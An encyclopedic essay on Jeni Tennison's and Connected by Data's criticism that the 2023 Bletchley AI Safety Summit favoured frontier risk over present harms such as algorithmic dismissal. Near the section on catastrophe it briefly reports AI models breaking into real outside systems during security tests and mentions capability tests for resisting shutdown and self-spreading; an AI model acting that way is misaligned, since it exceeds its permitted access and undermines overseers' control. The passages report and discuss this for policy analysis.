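# Jeni Tennison's criticism of the focus on frontier AI risk over present harms

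## Jeni Tennison and the Bletchley Park summit

Jeni Tennison is a British data policy specialist and the founder of Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities a say over the data and AI systems that affect them. Since 2023 she has criticised governments, especially the UK's, for treating AI safety as mainly about severe dangers from the most advanced models. She argues that this focus on frontier risk leads policymakers to neglect the people whom AI and automated decisions already harm, and to exclude them from decision-making. The AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, prompted her criticism.

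The best-known text in the dispute is an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. Tennison's campaign, Connected by Data, was one of three bodies that coordinated it. Her colleagues have also written about the summit in the campaign's newsletters and press releases. A claim in the letter or in a colleague's newsletter is therefore not necessarily Tennison's own, even where she plainly agrees with it.

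### Tennison and Connected by Data

In TPXimpact's *Empowering communities through data*, Tennison described taking a doctorate in psychology and artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when AI researchers were trying to model human knowledge and decision-making. She studied how to help experts who think about the world in different ways understand one another and reach agreement. That subject is closer to her later interest in collective decisions than to the language models of 2023.

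She then worked as a freelance developer and consultant, and for about five years was technical architect and lead developer of legislation.gov.uk, the public website for UK law. In 2012 she joined the Open Data Institute (ODI), which works with companies and governments on sharing data. According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Jeni Tennison*, she began there as technical director and became chief executive in 2016 and vice president in 2020. She has an OBE for services to technology and open data. She also co-chaired the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI, according to *Jeni Tennison*, a profile by her own campaign, Connected by Data. The UK government later named the partnership, an intergovernmental body, as one of the places already dealing with the risks it kept off the Bletchley agenda.

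Tennison founded Connected by Data in 2022. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, a March 2026 post on the organisation's website, she recalled drawing up the plans in late 2021, when the pandemic had shown how useful and how sensitive data about health, travel and finances could be. She wanted to explore collective data governance, in which the people affected by a use of data decide together how others may use it. About six months after the campaign began work, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the pressing debates shifted to generative AI. Tennison had expected some kind of shift. She planned from the start for the organisation to last three to five years, because she thought the problem of 2021 would not be the problem of 2026, and it is due to close in 2027. It has stayed small, with a turnover of around £400,000, and in 2023 all its staff worked part time.

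The campaign's stated aim is to give communities a "powerful say" over data and AI. In *Weeknotes*, Tennison (2023) distinguished this from the more common argument for consulting the public, that it helps developers make better products. She wrote that her organisation's purpose was to create a more equitable, just and sustainable world "by increasing people's power". She also admitted that leaving the ODI had meant unlearning an "insider mode" of talking about change. She thought she would probably never be comfortable calling people out, but said two colleagues had helped her become more emphatic.

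### How the summit came to be about the frontier

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Five months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak used the same wording in a speech at the Royal Society, as reported in LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023). His case for a summit now included existential risk, the chance that AI leads to human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

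The government's main investment was the £100 million it had set aside for a taskforce on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The trade publication UKAuthority described the taskforce's initial focus as public services. In September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. By October it was particularly concerned with systems that pose significant risks to public safety and global security.

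The industry was already using the word "frontier". In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected at once that the term was a moving target and let every existing model escape regulation. The UK Government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models". This definition is slightly but importantly wider, because "match" includes the best models already on sale. The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind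 ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

Strait's complaint thus fits the companies' wording better than the government's, though part of it still holds. The models that count as "today's most advanced" keep changing, so a model can drop out of the category while millions of people still use it. A system built for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants, will not normally fall into the category. The summit's organisers did include "specific narrow AI", but only where it might have dangerous capabilities similar to those they feared in frontier models.

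The summit's organisers focused on two risks from frontier AI. One was misuse, for instance by someone who uses a model to help prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions. The organisers classed misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as "wider societal risks", which they left to other forums.

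Officials gave two main reasons for the summit's focus on frontier AI. The first was that frontier models were improving so fast, and their abilities were so hard to predict even for their developers, that governments needed to discuss them urgently. The second was that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already working on the other risks, as were the UK departments carrying out the government's white paper on AI regulation. The summit was to be "complementary and not duplicative", and officials insisted that they did not mean to minimise the other risks. The same document defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to individuals, groups or whole nations. By that definition, unfair dismissal by an algorithm is a safety problem, but the government left it out of the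 summit because it thought other bodies should deal with it.

Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, thought the summit's scope was precise rather than evasive. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he pointed out that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. That is a good argument for holding a new meeting on frontier AI, but a weaker one for leaving bias and automation to other forums, since most of the nine had no seat on the international bodies the government named.

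Sunak set out the political case on 26 October. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes him on chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity losing control of AI completely. He told the public not to lose sleep over the last of these and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that, however uncertain these risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. He also said the UK would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A week earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing other nations to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

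### Who attended and what they agreed

The organisers capped the summit at around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the event, said this was because Bletchley Park was small and the government wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The official list of confirmed attendees, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 academic and civil society organisations. Half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

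Many of the 46 were universities and research institutes. Some, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, were known for their work on catastrophic risk. Others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, were known for their work on bias and accountability. The government therefore included civil society groups, even some critical of its framing. But the list had no trade unions in any category, and Connected by Data was not on it.

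Before the summit, ministers partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the industry association techUK and the Alan Turing Institute on four preparatory events, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted a roundtable with civil society groups. The government later told the UK Parliament that it had gathered feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders. Frank wrote that most of the civil society organisations in London the week of the summit met at the British Library instead. The library was the main venue of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events whose organisers described it in a report (AI Fringe, 2023) as expanding the discussion beyond frontier safety.

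The talks at Bletchley went beyond the official scope. According to the chair's statement, which the UK Government published, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but they also had a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. On the first day, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, made the critics' point in a speech at the American embassy. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to be thrown off his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

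The summit's main document was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union. It begins with AI's benefits and the areas where people already encounter it, including housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. It says AI poses significant risks in those areas too, and lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, calling all of them "critically important". It does not turn to frontier AI until the fourth paragraph, where it expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

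The declaration acknowledges both present harms and the risks of frontier AI, but the governments agreed to new work only on the frontier risks. Their agenda covered shared scientific evidence, risk-based national policies, tools for safety testing, a research network and further summits. They also backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On present harms, they welcomed what others were doing and promised to cooperate through existing forums.

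Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body, with the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its first partners, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists its functions as testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between countries and other parties. The institute's stated remit was broader than the summit's. One example of its testing work was a way to analyse training data for bias, and Sunak had promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

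### The open letter of 30 October 2023

Two days before the summit opened, the coalition published its letter to Sunak, complaining that the government had sidelined the people most affected by AI and was dwelling on remote dangers. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members, and the Open Rights Group (ORG), which campaigns on privacy and free expression online.

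The signatories were an unusually broad alliance. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn's press release on Connected by Data's website, lists the American union federation AFL-CIO and the European and international trade union confederations alongside Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International. The ODI, Tennison's former employer, also signed, as did individual academics and people associated with the Alan Turing Institute. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* mentions members of the House of Lords as well. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and also appear on the government's list of attendees, so some of the criticism came from organisations invited to the summit.

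Connected by Data did much of the public speaking for the letter. The press release quotes Adam Cantwell-Corn, its senior campaigns and policy officer, alongside Kate Bell of the TUC and Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, but does not quote Tennison. The *Financial Times* reported the story first. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 49 entries, including the news agencies AFP and AP, the *Guardian*, *New Scientist* and the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news, where a spokesperson for Connected by Data appeared. The total slightly overstates the letter's coverage, because the list itself notes that the online items only "mostly" refer to the letter or its press material. The letter's website drew about 4,600 unique visitors, which means far more people will have come across a line or two of the letter in the news than read the text.

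Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) announced that Tennison and a colleague would run a session called "Writing an alternative agenda for the AI Safety Summit" at the AI and Society Forum on 31 October. Her organisation also ran the People's Panel on AI, a small group of randomly selected members of the public who followed the Fringe and drew up recommendations.

The letter is a collective text, and the partners described their roles in it slightly differently. Both press releases use the word "coordinated", as does the November issue of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*. In her review of the year that December, Tennison called it "the Open Letter we led with the TUC and ORG" ("we" being Connected by Data). She counted it as joint action by civil society, which she had come to see as another form of the powerful voice she was campaigning for. Her review is good evidence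 that she supported the letter, but not that she chose its wording.

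## What AI safety should cover, and whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The open letter runs to about 300 words, and the signatories left part of their reasoning unstated. Going by the text that the TUC published, their case against the frontier-risk framing needs four premises:

1. AI already does serious harm, which many millions of people feel "in the here and now".
2. The existential risks of frontier AI are remote, and talk about them is speculation.
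3. Political attention is limited, so a government that concentrates on catastrophe will neglect present harms.
4. Tackling present harms will also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

The signatories complained only that the summit was "overly focused" on existential risk, without stating the premise about limited attention. Tennison came closer to stating it in her review of the year that December, writing that generative AI had created "a battle for attention" between long-term or existential risks and "present day actual impacts". She was describing the whole year's debate, and she attributed the battle to generative AI rather than to the people who warn of extinction. Her colleagues had been blunter in June 2023, when they complained in Connected by Data's newsletter of media "alarmism over existential risks" at the expense of thinking about the harms AI could already cause.

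The sentence about foundations makes this an argument about priorities, since people who thought future dangers were imaginary would have no reason to prepare for them. The wider dispute is between researchers in "AI ethics", who mostly study bias, surveillance and labour, and those who worry about AI systems powerful enough to escape human control. Some participants went further than arguing about priorities. In *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender contrasted wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". The editors of *Nature* urged readers in June 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and criticises.

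### Fired by algorithm

The letter's examples of present harm are dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and pressure on small businesses and artists. A British case that was before an employment tribunal when the letter came out shows how dismissal by algorithm can happen.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. At that time the app did not regularly ask him for selfies, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The company later stepped up its identity checks, using Microsoft's facial-recognition technology. Such checks compare a new photograph with one on file and can wrongly reject the right person. If they do so more often with black faces, black couriers will lose more work. In 2021 Uber Eats told Manjang it was removing his account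 because of "continued mismatches", which meant he could no longer get work through the app.

Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim* that Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats tried to have it struck out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023, a month before the open letter. Manjang applied three times to amend his claims as the company revealed more about its checks, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and a couriers' union funded the case, according to the commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024.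 Manjang has his account back and still works for Uber Eats.

Uber and Manjang settled before the final hearing, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP pointed out in *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024). They also disagreed about how far an algorithm had made the decision. Uber said its checks include "robust human review", while Manjang said no human had been involved in his. The case is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is good evidence that such a decision is hard to challenge, since it took Manjang almost two and a half years from filing his claim, with outside money, to get a settlement.

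One case does not show how common the problem is, but another has been reported. Big Issue's *'We need protection'* describes a report, from an organisation founded by a former Uber driver, which found that Just Eat had used faulty automated decisions to fire workers without explanation. Tennison told the magazine that employers should "ensure workers can challenge decisions that affect their work and opportunities". These cases involve software built for a single task, which the governments at Bletchley would not have examined however well they tested frontier models.

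It is harder to establish whether people are losing jobs because AI does the work itself. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms may be keeping their staff but hiring fewer beginners, which would fit both findings. That would seriously harm people starting work, but it would be well short of the mass automation that the summit's organisers had left to other forums.

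### How remote is catastrophe?

The usual reply to the charge of speculation is that preparation has to come before the harm. A government that waits for proof that an AI system can cause a catastrophe may not get it until the catastrophe happens. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that for risks in general, the greater the possible damage, the lower the probability at which people should start taking precautions. It also asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks.

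Clifford gave MPs a more concrete version a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, and said neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do. He thought all the risks under discussion should count as short-term.

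But if a danger need only be big enough to claim a minister's time, almost any imaginable disaster qualifies. The probabilities therefore still matter, and experts disagree about them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because such a system would have to overcome many physical limits and researchers would have chances to intervene. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. Most people would not call that chance remote, although the figure is a guess.

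A House of Lords committee took a position between the two, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but said catastrophe could not be ruled out. The near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Politicians could therefore agree with the signatories that present harms should come first, but have quite different harms in mind.

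In mid-2023, Tennison objected to a new paper on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised her objection as saying that every AI behaviour feared in the paper, such as resisting shutdown, spreading, finding security weaknesses or influencing people, was something that people, companies or governments might do too. He replied that he did not think these considerations pointed in the direction she supposed. His summary is sarcastic, and the conclusion he attributed to her, that there was "nothing to worry about", may well be stronger than her own. He was right on the narrow point, because the great damage that companies and governments can do by these means is a reason to worry about a machine that could use them too. The comparison works better as a point about remedies, since societies already have laws and institutions for restraining powerful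 organisations.

The word "remote" has held up less well than the rest of the letter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its own models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they allow investigators to study loss of control as well as speculate about it.

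### Does concern about extinction distract the public?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the fullest version of the attention premise. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a public debate tends to settle on one thing. This is plausible, but it does not follow that present harms from AI lose out. Worry about extinction might instead displace some unrelated subject, or make people more suspicious of AI in general.

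*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew in the interest and money, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Tennison's sentence fits that explanation quite well, since it also starts with generative AI.

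Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

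The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in June. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

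One result pointed towards distraction: in the May experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in June. However, only the May experiment included British participants, so the June experiment could not test whether the effect holds in Britain.

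A more serious limit is that the experiments measured public concern after a handful of headlines, whereas the signatories were complaining about a prime minister's agenda. Ministers have limited time, and officials can spend it on bioweapons even while voters stay worried about biased algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly interprets the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

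Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, thinks the argument fails for policy as well. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him admitting that he was "wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. He had come to think the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were reluctant to work together. His example was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the week of the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data itself called the order "pretty comprehensive".

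The summit helped the critics in a similar way, by giving journalists a reason to report the letter.

### A bill on automated decisions

British spending gives some support to the premise that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government would fund the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade at the same level as the taskforce, which had £100 million over two years. Earlier in 2023 the department had announced about £31 million for university work on responsible and trustworthy AI, according to Connected by Data. The gap suggests that the institute's work was a higher priority for ministers, but these figures don't show that present harms would have got the money if the institute had not.

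Legislation is a better test, because Parliament was then considering the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have loosened the rule on automated decisions. UK law at the time allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people by automated means alone only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, her written evidence to MPs, Tennison argued that the bill "removes important citizen data rights and undermines existing safeguards". Open Rights Group's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* warned that the bill would weaken protections around AI and automated decisions and make it harder to complain.

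The summit did not crowd out this kind of work. Ministers still had time for automated decisions, and they used it to relax the rules. The government carried the bill over into the new parliamentary session that November and, as Connected by Data pointed out, boasted in its briefing notes that the bill had been "co-designed with industry, for industry". The bill returned to the Commons on 29 November and reached the Lords a week later, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*.

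In her December review, Tennison attributed the bill's easy passage to the way Parliament works, not to the summit: committee members were not experts and had too little time, the governing party had a built-in majority, and ministers added many amendments at the last minute. She found it "pretty shocking" that the only hope of real scrutiny lay with unelected peers. MPs would have lacked time and expertise even without a summit.

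The bill fell when Parliament broke up for the 2024 general election. The new Labour government then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which takes much the same approach. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means alone in many more situations, as long as they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, so they would generally cover a face check like Manjang's. But a company that rejects someone for a loan or a job will often be able to use the looser rule.

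Two governments of different parties thus arrived at similar rules, one of them well after excitement about the Bletchley summit had faded. Both wanted to make data easier for businesses to use, which explains the rules better than distraction by frontier risk does. The signatories had good reason to say that ministers were neglecting people subject to automated decisions, but a summit with a wider agenda would probably not have changed the law.

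### Present harms as preparation for later ones

Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied. He also denied that the summit had left bias out. At one roundtable the AI Safety Institute had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian added that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold".

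Both men were defending an event they had helped to run, and Clifford's answer was less firm than it sounds. He told the same MPs that countries still disagreed about whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, and he called the label question "semantics". But the label affects what the staff of a new public body with "safety" in its name test and what they leave to others. Clifford's example also came from a large language model, so his concession covers bias in frontier systems but not most of the software in the letter's examples.

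Several academics have tried to bring the two camps together. Sætra and Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), argued that people should separate the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, or neither short-term nor long-term risks will be managed properly. Kasirzadeh, in *Two types of AI existential risk*, distinguished a sudden, decisive disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until some shock brings it down. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argued that harms from existing AI could worsen other existential risks, though it offered this as a first step and left estimates of likelihood to later research.

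If these arguments about accumulation are right, present harms deserve attention even from someone who cares only about extinction. The signatories made a slightly different claim, that dealing with present harms builds the capacity to manage later ones. Tennison came nearest to defending it in *Let's give people power over AI*, an article written with her colleague Tim Davies. They discussed Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. Horizon did not use AI, they noted, but they took from the scandal the lesson that people must be "heard and trusted" when they report that software has gone wrong.

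That lesson would also apply to a far more powerful system. Regulators who can demand a company's records, and workers who can report a fault and get an answer, would be useful whatever the technology. Other kinds of preparation carry over less easily. Clifford told MPs that testing for the worst cyber and biological threats takes national security knowledge that AI companies lack. Work on fair hiring would not supply that knowledge. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that measures against one kind of harm seldom hinder work on the other, but it also acknowledges that some short-term solutions would not scale.

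Tennison's position does not depend on settling this. She has not based her case on present harms building up to a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh's argument would allow. Her interest in how politicians and the media divide their attention puts her closer to what Sætra and Danaher call the politics of risk. In her view, a courier who loses his work because of a faulty face check deserves policymakers' attention whether or not his case helps anyone control a superintelligence.

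## Who should decide about AI

Tennison wants people like that courier to have a say in decisions about AI, as well as more attention from policymakers. She thinks the way governments and companies talk about frontier AI makes it harder for them to take part.

### Who counts as an expert

Tennison made the argument most fully in an essay she wrote with Davies for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty. They thought public discussion in 2023 had dwelt on AI's risks and complexity, implying that only people at the leading technology firms understood enough to have an opinion. If people accept this, they argued, AI's builders "get to set the terms for its deployment and regulation", and anyone who objects looks like a Luddite. Tennison and Davies would rather treat people who have lived with automated decisions as "the real experts on AI's impact".

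An engineer can know how a model works without knowing how it affects a benefits claim or a warehouse shift, and a claimant can know the effect on their claim without understanding the model. Clifford's evidence to MPs helps Tennison's case, because he admitted that developers could not predict what their own next models would be able to do. But claimants could not have predicted this either, and engineers and biologists do know more about whether a model can help someone design a virus.

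Tennison and Davies also wrote that stories about AI as new, complex or "frontier" "intentionally disrupt" people's ability to question it. They gave no evidence that anyone intends this, but their argument does not depend on intent, because a minister who sincerely believes that only a few laboratories understand AI will still consult those laboratories first.

In a talk at Cambridge (*The Technology and Democracy Conference*), Tennison (2024) argued that fear also discourages people from engaging with AI. They hear that AI is for experts and might destroy humanity, "or at least take our jobs", so they see it as a threat from which they cannot hope to benefit. Some stop sharing their health data or avoid digital services, which leaves AI to those who already feel competent. Meanwhile, organisations that can afford data, computing power and expensive staff build tools that bring them more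 data and money.

Fear can also lead people to act. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities in a growing number of countries organising against the data centres that AI needs. Even the most advanced AI depends on local sites, and residents can sometimes say no to them.

### Global models and local decisions

In her review of 2023, Tennison wrote that the excitement about generative AI had also caused "a subtle drag on conversations about the role of the public". If the AI that matters is a handful of worldwide services, then the public that should have a say is the whole world. Consulting everyone would mean working out how to run such a large exercise, who represents whom, and how to allow for regional differences. People could easily conclude from these difficulties that public participation is impractical.

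She thought this put most of the decisions in the wrong place. Organisations install and adapt AI in workplaces, schools and neighbourhoods, and she expected them increasingly to fine-tune general-purpose models (train them further on narrower material) for those settings. In their essay, she and Davies said residents might accept predictive policing software that sends patrols to streets with a run of burglaries, but object if police used it to stop and search more people in areas with large ethnic minority communities. They might welcome a chatbot that deals with broadband faults but reject one that replaces mental health support. A world assembly could not settle such questions, so Tennison wanted more people to learn how to run local deliberations, instead of building ever larger ones.

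Tennison's argument is persuasive about how people use AI, but much less so about how companies develop it. A school can turn down a chatbot, but it cannot decide how the developer trains the model or whether the developer releases it. If someone used a frontier model to make a biological weapon, the victims might live in towns that had never adopted the model. Governments had called the Bletchley summit to discuss dangers of that kind. Tennison allowed for them, writing that "some global deliberation might be necessary", but that was not her main proposal.

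*The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) contrasted "thin" engagement, such as polling, with "thick" engagement, in which people build relationships and argue things through. Polls reach many people, which can be vital for legitimacy, but they record first reactions. Thick engagement needs small groups, such as the patients of one hospital. Tennison therefore favoured many small dialogues that feed into a larger one. In Connected by Data's version, teachers run classes about generative AI in education and send the results to a central platform.

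Her most ambitious example came from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. To tackle deepfake investment scams, organisers sent 200,000 text messages and let anyone help set the agenda online. They then invited a demographically representative group of 450 citizens to deliberate in groups of ten, and used language models to combine the proposals. The final package won more than 85% support across party lines. Involving large numbers of people is evidently less of an obstacle than Tennison suggested in 2023, at least within one country and on one well-defined problem. But the person or model that summarises dozens of conversations has a good deal of influence over what legislators hear.

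### Why work leads

Tennison used to think health was ahead of other sectors, because medical researchers routinely involve patients. By the end of 2023 she thought work was ahead instead, "because unions understand power dynamics and the need for negotiation". Her example was the agreement that the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had just won from the Hollywood studios after a strike of almost five months. The agreement bars studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it, and requires studios to disclose when material they give writers came from AI.

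The writers needed to know what studios might do with a language model, not how one works, and they could stop work until the studios agreed to limits. A panel of patients can advise a hospital but has no comparable way to make the hospital follow its advice.

Unions have continued to bargain over AI. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that the writers approved a new contract in April 2026. In June, American screen actors approved a deal that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. Only about 19% of eligible members voted, more than 90% of them in favour.

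The model is hard to copy where people have not organised. Tennison called sectors that already have representative bodies the "low-hanging fruit". Loan applicants and benefit claimants, who were among the people the summit's critics were most concerned about, have nothing like the Writers Guild.

### Regulatory capture at Bletchley

The signatories of the coalition's open letter made the sharper accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to suit themselves. They described frontier systems as the work of "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". In the press release, Tennison's colleague Cantwell-Corn complained of the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". Tennison's own argument, that power over data and AI reinforces itself, is broader and would hold even if no company had influenced the summit.

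AI is a likely field for regulatory capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the danger grows when technology changes fast, regulators know less than the industry, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and most of those experts work for the companies.

The Bletchley summit provided some evidence of this. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* pointed out that the organisers' phrase "frontier AI" echoed the name of the industry's own Frontier Model Forum. The guest list included no trade unions and, by UKTN's count, 34 technology companies. Eleven of the attending organisations published their own protest letter. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that the willingness of so many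 companies to sign up to a risk-based approach "immediately set off red flags".

All this shows that the companies had access and probably influenced the vocabulary, but not that they changed a decision. They also had to hear criticism. On the second day, Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, told government leaders and AI executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

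In the classic form of regulatory capture, large firms lobby for expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The governments at Bletchley made no binding rules, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing regulation than sought new barriers against competitors. The facts better support a milder charge, that the companies kept voluntary arrangements for their newest models while the summit left products already in use to other forums. The civil society chapter of the AI Fringe report, to which Connected by Data contributed, cited "strong evidence" that voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit do not make companies put safety first.

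Many of the people who warn of catastrophe would agree with that chapter. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, a university professor, signed both that call and the statement on extinction. No AI company would have designed such a pause for its own benefit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* stated on the day the summit opened that not every safety rule represents regulatory capture. The heads of the leading laboratories also signed the extinction statement, so a warning reveals little about a person's motives. The policies people ask governments to adopt are a better guide, and campaigners who wanted a pause had as much reason as Tennison to be disappointed by voluntary testing.

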